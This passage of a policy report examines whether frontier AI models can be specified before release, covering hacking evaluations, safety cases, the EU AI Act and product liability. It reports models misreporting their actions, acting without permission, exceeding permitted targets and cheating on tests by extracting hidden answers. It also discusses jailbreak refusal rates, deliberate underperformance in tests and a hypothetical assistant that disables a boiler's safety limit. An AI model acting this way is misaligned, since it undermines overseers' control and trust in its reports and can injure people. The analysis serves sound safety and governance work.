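| ExploitBench, exploiting known flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench, analysing programs without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 only | 5.5% | 39.0% |
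| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |

Sol already scored above 50% on five of the first seven tests, and no gain was larger than 34 percentage points. Other evidence of Sol's strength also came before Astra appeared. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol completed 7 of 11 long scenarios at least once and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Sol also had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.

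Substantial partial progress was therefore visible on other tests. Since a long attack needs many of these skills in sequence, moderate gains on each could explain the jump, though the table does not prove this. A forecaster also could not have used the table to predict which model would first get through Zero Energy, because gains on single tests ranged from 1 point to more than 33.

The second-to-last row exaggerates Astra's lead over Sol. OpenAI built this test from recent flaws because older ones might have appeared in the models' training data. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that Sol's 5.5% is an artefact of a 300-turn limit, which customers using the model at its highest setting would not face. Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which reduces Astra's lead from sevenfold to a little over threefold, still a large gain in a single generation.

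AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier networks. Those networks contained a planted way in, so models had less need to do original research there. Earlier models may have been capable of some of this behaviour but not shown it because the tests didn't call for it.

Once a model succeeds every time, its success rate can no longer show improvement, but lower time and cost can. A typical success with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 39% as much as with its predecessor, a difference that a report listing only "solved" for both models would not have shown.

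### How OpenAI rated and released the Astra models

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra's hacking ability. It had rated Sol and other earlier models "High". OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

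The company delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). At the start of September it confirmed the Critical rating but still announced a broad release, with the strongest hacking capabilities restricted at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying customers got it over the next few days. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November with the same rating. AISI tested a version of it from 10 to 13 November, shortly before launch, and published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, when both models were already on sale.

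After similar discoveries, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI sold Astra widely but limited what it would do. Astra's ordinary version helps with tasks like reviewing and repairing code but refuses to write exploits. A specification for such a product has to describe the safeguards as well as the model, because someone who gets past the safeguards can still use the capability.

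OpenAI tested Astra and Sol with requests designed to trick them into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The refusal rate alone does not give the odds that a real attack would succeed, because OpenAI also monitors use and, according to its safety overview, applies stricter refusals to users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

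Outside testers did not agree on every part of the rating. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI reported that experts running the model without safeguards had used it to break hardened browsers and operating systems, and AISI said that its own results supported the Critical rating. The testers used different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Specifying that a model "cannot break into hardened systems" would therefore mean little without a description of those systems.

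### GPT-6.1 Astra and faults of conduct

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The public account comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model was less inclined than its predecessor to give up on work, but it was worse in two other respects. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

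These are faults in the model's conduct, and nobody suggested that it had gained a new capability. They still matter to buyers, because a company that lets a model act on its behalf needs to know whether the model will ask first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult. By her account, training that fixed one fault could easily have caused the other. Even a minor update therefore needs a full set of conduct tests. In this case, the tests found the faults before release, and OpenAI did not ship the product.

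The results of conduct tests also depend on the situations that testers construct. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks, in which Sol, an older model, went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. On 28 September, after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. These comparisons point in opposite directions, so one kind of test is evidently not enough to support the broad claim that a model stays within its authorised scope.

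Cheating can also make measurements of a model's capability unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated ability on software tasks depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on tests of AI research, and Anthropic excluded the affected runs from the final scores.

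Those research tests also did little to distinguish Mythos Preview from other recent models, which had likewise exceeded nearly all the thresholds Anthropic had set for ruling out a dangerous level of ability. The company relied mainly on daily use of the model, supported by a survey of 18 people, to conclude that it could not replace Anthropic's researchers. One of the 18 thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic says it is less confident in its own conclusion than it was for any earlier model.

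### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. According to the joint statement published by OpenAI, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and rescheduled their own switch to the newer standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

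According to the statement, one reason for such tests is to let defenders act before anyone sells a model with the same ability. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) carries a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend this research. The companies appear to have continued it, arguing that a pause would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

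An earlier result had pointed in this direction. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to improve attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened form of a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. But the announcement came more than three months after partners had received the model, and expert researchers need time to succeed in this field. Tests in the weeks before a release can easily miss such an ability.

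Cryptography also differs from the benchmarks behind most scaling curves because testers have no list of correct answers. They can check whether an attack works, but nobody knew these weaknesses existed. The companies could reasonably have expected their new models to be better at mathematics, but it is much harder to see how they could have predicted which algorithm would fail. They are withholding their methods and the exact timing, so outsiders cannot tell how much the human researchers contributed or whether earlier models had come close.

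### What case reports leave out

Almost everything known about these four cases comes from the developers or from testers who depend on them for access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published summary of the Sol tests. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, which helps readers judge the report, but they still can't know what an unrestricted report would have contained. Withholding detail can be justified, as with the cryptographic weaknesses, but it still limits what outsiders can check.

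Striking results are also more likely to be published. A release on which every test came out as expected attracts little notice, so four prominent cases cannot show how often new models surprise their makers. The companies also published no dated forecasts of these models' hacking or cryptographic skills before testing them. AISI's failed prediction for Zero Energy is useful because it committed the institute to an answer. In the other cases, readers have to infer expectations from trend lines and from how quickly people changed their plans.

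The largest gap in the record is the capabilities nobody has found. Tests before release caught a dangerous skill in Mythos Preview and a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, but if testers missed a capability and no user has found it since, there is no case to report. There is therefore no count of misses to compare with what the tests caught.

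## What each view implies for assurance before release

Because nobody can count the capabilities that testers miss, some people conclude that better testing will never be enough. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. New capabilities emerge unpredictably as developers build larger models.
2. A developer therefore cannot list everything a model can do when it releases it.
3. Without that list, the developer cannot specify the product.
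4. Nobody should sell an unspecified product on ordinary terms, so companies cannot sell advanced AI as an ordinary consumer product.

### Who defends the argument

Few people defend all four steps in this form, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes a careful case for the first two. It describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. Sudden gains are one reason for this. Others are that people improve models after release with new prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and that nobody can test a model on every possible task. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, for example, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

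Anderljung and colleagues want governments to set safety standards for the most capable of these models and make sure developers follow them. They do not conclude that companies must stop selling these models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, base their argument on how developers make a model. A review in Lawfare quotes their phrase for such systems, "grown, not crafted", and Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the process is a bit like growing an organism. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that they consider the work closer to alchemy than science. They conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, a far broader restriction than a rule about consumer sales.

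Their reason does not depend on sudden jumps. Even if every capability rose smoothly, the developer could not read the model's functions off a design, as the maker of a pocket calculator can. But a grown product can still be specified. A seed merchant can test a sample of wheat and print the germination rate on the sack. That works because wheat does only a few things that matter to the buyer, and farmers have long experience of it. A language model has a far wider range of behaviour and a much shorter history, and these two differences are a bigger obstacle to specifying it than the fact that it is grown.

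### An incomplete list and a missing specification

The claim about emergence is only partly true, but disproving it would not give us a complete list of what a model can do, because people can ask it for anything. The argument's weakest step is concluding that a product has no specification because this list is incomplete. No maker lists everything a product can do. A kettle can boil eggs, prop open a door or scald a child, and its manual may mention only one of these. But the maker can set limits. If the element draws at most three kilowatts and switches off when the water boils, an inspector doesn't need a list of every use to know roughly how much harm the kettle can do.

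A model has no comparable physical limit for its developer to specify, so the developer needs another way to limit what the product might do. People who disagree about emergence recommend different ways of doing this.

### Safety margins, if the jumps are real

If a capability can appear suddenly between one model and the next, failing to find it in the current model is weak evidence that the next one will lack it. The developer needs advance warning, and needs to know how far ahead that warning is reliable.

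Suppose a developer can fine-tune its current model to tell whether a particular skill will appear at up to 4 times the training compute, roughly the longest range that Snell and colleagues achieved, and it finds no sign of the skill. That result covers a next model trained with 3 times the compute. But if the next model uses 10 times the compute, the skill could appear at 5 or 8 times without warning.

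The developer could first train an intermediate model at 3 times the compute and repeat the forecast, which would then reach 12 times. That adds 30% to the compute for the large run. But compute is not the only thing that changes between models:

| Next model | Increase in training compute | Equivalent increase in capability | Within a 4× warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe | 3× | 3× | Yes |
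| Same recipe | 10× | 10× | No |
| New recipe that needs half the compute for the same result | 3× | 6× | No |
| Same recipe, with added tools worth a fivefold increase | 3× | 15× | No |

Even the first row is optimistic, because the forecast can be off by a factor of nearly three in compute. A developer that allowed for this error could rely on the warning only up to about 1.4 times its current compute.

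Anderljung and colleagues propose that a standard could limit each new model to a fixed multiple of the compute used for the largest model already known to be safe, with an allowance for more efficient training. They do not choose a multiple. A limit of four would have been a constraint, because in every model family that Wei and colleagues listed, the largest model used more than four times the compute of the second largest.

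They also recommend testing copies of the model that the developer saves partway through training. A developer that finds a dangerous skill in one of these copies can stop training before the skill gets stronger, and can guard the copy more closely against theft. The copies have not had the later training that adds many skills, so testers would probably have to fine-tune them to learn much from testing them.

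Anderljung and colleagues would treat a model with no known severe risk differently at release from one that testers are confident is safe. If the tests left notable uncertainty, the developer would keep the parameters away from high-risk groups, watch for new techniques that make the model more dangerous, and lift the restrictions after perhaps 12 months without new evidence of danger. The developer would also repeat a lighter version of the tests about every three months and before any large update.

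All of this assumes that the developer can still withdraw the model. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A developer can't recall such copies, so for a model with freely available parameters, the whole safety margin has to be in place before release.

### Published forecasts, if metrics create the jumps

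Schaeffer and colleagues' work suggests a more relaxed approach. If a skill improves smoothly, a developer can track a continuous measure of it across models and publish a forecast before training the next one. The forecast should give the measure, the expected score and a range, so that outsiders can check it against the finished model.

The developer would still have to decide what score should trigger action, and smooth measures make it easy to act too late. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's The Last Ones, all equally hard, and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 93% it completes the attack about 10% of the time, and at 98% about 52%. A developer that waited for a round number like 95% would already have a model that completes the attack about 19% of the time.

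Choosing the measure is also difficult. In an appendix on the "mirage" paper, Anderljung and colleagues ask whether a wrong answer in mathematics is better when it is numerically closer or when it results from a single wrong operation. Suppose a model has to multiply 6 by 8. An answer of 50 is closer to 48 than 14 is, but a model that answers 14 may have added correctly instead of multiplying. Two reasonable measures would rank these answers in opposite orders and might give different forecasts.

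The greater limitation is that a developer can forecast only the capabilities it has thought to measure. Even a developer that fully accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' account still needs staged release and monitoring for other capabilities, though it can leave a smaller margin around those it measured.

### The argument that a model is too weak to do harm

Nuclear and aviation companies often set out their reasoning in a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could use, ordered from those that suit weaker models to those that suit stronger ones:

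- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: it could not do so with the protective measures around it.
- Trustworthiness: it could do serious harm, but behaves well.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Inability is the simplest of these. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote that developers of the models then in use largely relied on it, whether or not they spelled it out. Their template for hacking starts with a broad claim and works down to a test result:

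1. The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable hacking risk.
2. It divides attacks into known and new kinds, then breaks the known kinds into scenarios. In one, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure.
3. It chooses test tasks to stand in for each scenario, such as puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters.
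4. It measures how well people with different levels of skill do on those tasks.
5. It tests the model with thorough elicitation. If the model does not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer concludes that the scenario is not a concern.

A developer would test at least the easiest scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the objection that an AI may use strategies with no human equivalent, so comparisons with human skill could understate the risk.

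Attacks that nobody has invented yet are a bigger problem. The developer cannot list them, so the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline. These precautions are sensible, but they do not show that the model lacks any given capability. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the template for resting its claim about new attacks directly on evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that harm could spread faster than anyone can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

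The template's inability argument also relies in part on smooth scaling, which the two sides dispute. A model might deliberately perform badly in a test, and fine-tuning should expose this unless the model's abilities have suddenly jumped. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the developer could monitor the model family's scaling trend for evidence against such a jump.

Buhl and colleagues add a buffer for improvements after release. In their sketch, the safety case allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and supporting software, plus further training with about a tenth of the original compute. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case. The buffer is a sound idea, but a developer that had set one just before step-by-step prompting became known would probably have made it too small.

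The same sketch defines an unacceptable risk as an annual chance of 1 in 10 million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test could confirm that a system's risk is below that threshold. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Goemans and colleagues stated their target in words instead, because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical one.

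*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an established method for rating confidence to the hacking template, and accepts that a typical safety case leaves some doubt. But the inability argument fails once testers find the capability or cannot rule it out. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, so a case for release had to rest on safeguards.

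*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reaches a similar conclusion about a safety case taken from Google DeepMind. Many of the objections it lists would defeat an inability argument on its own, but they weaken the revised case less because that case depends mainly on control. The paper argues that there are strong reasons to remove the inability argument altogether.

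That may go too far as a general rule, because a developer can still argue that a model lacks one capability when it can no longer argue that the model lacks another. In April 2026 Anthropic still maintained that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers, though it plainly could not have said that the model was unable to hack. Small or narrow models may also remain weak enough for an argument from inability to work.

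Feakins and colleagues' more basic complaint is that AI developers call a model safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it at release. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case for a model to begin before training and cover choices such as changing the training process to limit what the model learns about weapons. This would reduce dangers the developer has already identified, but it would do less about unexpected ones because a model's developer, unlike an engine's designer, doesn't know what each part does.

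### Specifying the system instead of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that it is usually a mistake to ask whether a model is safe, because the answer depends mostly on where and how someone uses it. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page or file, which the model has no access to, so a developer could prevent it from writing phishing emails only by blocking all emails.

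Anderljung and colleagues partly agree. They write that whether an action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that developers cannot see while building the model. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and would put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners. They would use attack tests as an early warning of what criminals may soon be able to do. They also want outsiders to run those tests, since a developer may regret finding an attack it cannot prevent.

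On this view, a useful specification describes the whole system and its permissions. A company that uses a model to process invoices might specify that:

- the system can read the invoice folder and no other files
- it can prepare payments, but an employee must approve any above £500
- it has no access to the internet
- only the accounts department can send it requests.

These limits are more like the kettle's maximum power than a list of capabilities. Even if the model turns out to be unexpectedly good at chemistry, the system still cannot pay anyone £10,000 without approval. An inspector can check each limit by trying to break it, without knowing how the model works.

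Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions, such as that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children in any setting. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements in favour of either do not help. This is a fair correction to the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but less so to the essay itself, where they say that testing and adjusting models is still useful.

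Limits on a system also need testing where people will use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. It seemed accurate in its developer's checks but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The tool had a narrow, clear purpose, so defining a product's use tightly does not guarantee that it will work well.

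Permissions also become less reliable as models improve, because software enforces most of them and the strongest models can find unknown flaws in software. "No access to the internet" is a reliable entry only if the model cannot break out of its restrictions, or never tries to. The developer needs an inability argument to show the first and a trustworthiness argument to show the second. A system-level specification therefore still depends on a claim about the model, but a much smaller one, because the developer has to consider one set of barriers instead of every possible harm.

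The most practical objection is that companies sell general access. When millions of people can type anything into a chat window or build their own software on the model, the developer does not know what the system is. The developer would have to specify every use, which brings back the problem of listing what the model can do. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that most organisations do not systematically list ways to misuse their systems, and that there is little guidance on how to divide responsibility between companies when a product combines parts from several suppliers. Many harms become visible only after someone has built the model into an application.

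A business that uses a model to process invoices could specify the model's permissions, and the developer could supply the test results and known weaknesses that the business needs to decide what to permit. For its own general chat service, the developer could still limit which tools the model can use, monitor accounts for misuse and restrict the most dangerous functions to customers whose identity it has verified. Products with the widest range of uses would therefore have the weakest specifications. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without these limits.

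Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect very capable models to stay widely available and do not assume that strict limits on access will hold. They want society's resilience to become central to managing the risks. Measures such as better email filters and faster software repairs would help whichever account of emergence is right, but they would not tell a buyer what a particular product does.

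### The comparison with medicines

Medicines show that a company can specify and sell a product without fully understanding it. Scientists still debate exactly how paracetamol relieves pain. Before a regulator approves a new drug, the maker usually tries it on a small group of people and then on larger groups of patients. The leaflet lists the drug's uses, dose and known side effects, and who should not take it. Doctors control access to the riskier drugs, and regulators continue to collect reports of harm after approval.

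Drug trials can miss harmful reactions. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect up to 1 patient in 1,000. The maker of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it in 2004, after five years on sale, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Regulators accept that they will sometimes learn of such harms late, and they have ways to act when they do.

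Drug leaflets are a good answer to the claim that a product with unknown properties cannot have a specification. A leaflet describes what happened under stated conditions and is not a complete list of what the drug can do. A system card could do the same by stating the tasks, tools, token limits and safeguards in each test. The comparison with drugs also has some public support. In a January 2022 poll cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 52% of Americans favoured having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

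The comparison with drug trials fails in at least two ways. A drug treats particular conditions, so researchers can decide before a trial what would count as success, but a general model has no single purpose and no single outcome to measure. An approved tablet also stays the same, so last year's trial is still good evidence about it. Developers update their models and users find new ways to get more out of them, so last year's test results may no longer be good evidence, even for a model whose parameters have not changed.

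The people at risk also differ. Most side effects harm the patient who took the drug, who may have accepted the risk in return for a benefit. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims haven't accepted any such risk. Rare side effects also occur by chance, while an attacker searches for the rare request that works, then repeats it or shares it. Some medicines share these problems, since people misuse opioids and the overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, but drug trials are not designed to measure either.

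Time is another difference. Kapoor and colleagues note that clinical trials take years, and ask how to make them faster. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. A trial that took years would finish long after the model was out of date, while a shorter one would miss harms that develop slowly. AI developers have advantages in other respects. They can run a model millions of times without risking a patient, every customer gets an identical copy, and a company that hosts its own model can switch it off for everyone in a day.

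Drug approval also protects people mainly at the point of sale, but some of the dangers of AI arise earlier. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many proposed rules don't address what is needed to create powerful AI safely. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a developer can use it internally for months without selling it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test flights. Under a similar rule, a developer would need permission to train or use a powerful system, well before there was a product to specify.

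## What laws and company safety frameworks require developers to know

Under the EU's AI Act and California's main law on advanced AI, developers have to say what they intend a model to do and, for the most advanced models, look for certain very serious risks. They don't have to list everything the model can do. Product liability law applies after somebody has been hurt, when a court may have to decide what anyone could have known beforehand.

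### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it mainly had in mind systems with a set function, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act's rules for these systems depend on their "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. An employer can check the ranking software against its stated purpose.

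A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme, because the Act defines it as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the developer markets it. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) still requires the technical documentation to cover "the tasks that the model is intended to perform" and the kinds of system that can include it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires developers to give the same information to companies building products on the model.

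A developer can fill in this entry truthfully and still omit a capability nobody has found. The makers of AI Dungeon would have done this if they had written "fantasy role-playing".

The Act adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses one. That is about four times the compute Google used for the largest version of PaLM. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Compute is a crude guide to capability, so the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

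### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed it. Its safety chapter sets requirements for forecasts, tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

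For the forecasts, signatories divide each major risk into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they must explain the assumptions behind it.

Forecasting when a model will reach one known danger is much easier than forecasting its full list of skills, but the date can still be badly wrong. Suppose a developer's next tier for hacking requires a model to complete tasks eight times as long as its current model can, which means three doublings. AISI's November 2025 estimate of a doubling every 8 months would put that tier 24 months away. Its February 2026 estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months would put it 14 months away. Signatories are still discussing the forecasting method, and CADE's *PAI Code of Practice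 meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that forecasting was a key topic at the third meeting of their taskforce.

The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. Their testing must include open-ended tests for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", so benchmarks for known tasks are not enough. The Code does not specify how much open-ended testing would be enough, and it is hard to see how anyone could set a pass mark for it.

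The standard for elicitation is clearer. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as likely misusers could, and must match the tools and software that customers are expected to use. Their methods can include larger token budgets, better scaffolds and fine-tuning. Outsiders can partly check whether companies comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' models against this requirement, recording details such as flexible token limits in hacking tests.

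Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November, although OpenAI's own testers may have had much longer.

Before accepting a risk, signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. The Code gives no figure for this margin, but signatories should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. A failed prediction like AISI's for Zero Energy would be a good reason to widen the margin.

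A developer can skip outside testing for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. A model qualifies if it scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks and the developer knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk. This saves effort on minor releases, but a new skill that those benchmarks don't cover could go unnoticed.

After release, signatories monitor the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They also file a report with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the release and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Signatories must update the report if new tools, further training or more computing time materially change what the model can do, and normally at least every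 six months for their most capable models. If the risk becomes unacceptable, they may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

These provisions fit the evidence on elicitation well, because they treat a test result as valid only for a limited time and under stated conditions. But the report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

### Liability for a capability found after release

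The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It will apply to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, while the old law continues to cover earlier ones. The directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance, a legal information service, cites a recital that treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

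People can claim for death, injury and damage to private property or data. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to "acquire new features" after sale. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability just by showing that it never intended the use that caused the harm.

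A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect is due to software, or to a missing safety update, within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a company that hosts its own model will rarely be able to use the defence.

The other is the state-of-knowledge defence. The manufacturer must prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The exception for software does not apply to this defence. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice held that similar wording in the old law referred to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's usual practice.

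Suppose a company starts selling a household assistant in February 2027. The assistant runs on a language model that the company hosts, and it can adjust a customer's heating. The boiler's software limits the water temperature, and the assistant never got past that limit in the company's tests. The model's parameters are still the same in October, when a customer asks for hotter water. The assistant finds an unknown flaw in the boiler's software and removes the limit, and the water scalds a child.

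The family could probably show a defect, because asking for hotter water is foreseeable use and people can expect an assistant to leave a safety limit alone. The boiler's manufacturer may also be liable, but this would not reduce what the family can claim from the assistant's company. The result then depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

| What people knew | Would the state-of-knowledge defence succeed? |
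|---|---|
| In February, researchers already knew that a token limit 20 times higher reveals this kind of skill, but the company used the lower limit. | Probably not. The knowledge existed, even if the company did not use it. |
| In June, someone publishes a new prompting method that reveals the skill, and the company does not retest the model. | Probably not, but the wording leaves room for argument. |
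| Until the accident, nobody knew a method that would have revealed the skill. | Probably, unless national law has removed the defence. |

The June case is uncertain because the directive refers to knowledge at the time of release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The company could argue that the word "or" lets it rely only on what was known at the February release. A court might well reject that reading because it would make the reference to control almost pointless, but no court has yet ruled on the new text.

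Even in the last case, the family could describe the defect as the company's reliance on a single piece of software to prevent the assistant from making the water dangerously hot. Developers have known for years that tests miss capabilities, and an engineer could have discovered this defect in February without knowing about the model's hacking skill. The company would be in a stronger position if it had also fitted an independent temperature limit.

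Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, it can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the family shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

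Whether developers can use the state-of-knowledge defence may also vary by country. Member states can keep existing rules that deny it, or introduce new ones for specific kinds of product if they can justify them in the public interest.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover even models they use only internally. When they release a new model, they must state its intended uses and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

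New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Neither law requires a government tester to approve a model before release. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, both laws and the EU's AI Act drew on frameworks that companies had already written for themselves. What SB 53 requires a developer to know therefore depends heavily on what the developer has promised to find out, and it would be hard to catch a company breaking vague promises.

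### The frameworks of three companies

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in 2023. Under it, the company would test a model each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold safety margin in effective compute before a dangerous capability appeared, so a model that passed would still have a factor of 1.5 to spare at the next test.

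Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer and that one set of tests had not been designed to establish it. The company considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. By August 2026 it was less sure, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its case on misaligned models that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

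The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also require testing and precautions, but they organise them differently.

| Framework | When the company tests or reports | Margin for untested gains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every 3 to 6 months, with an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | No fixed figure; expected progress can count towards one threshold |
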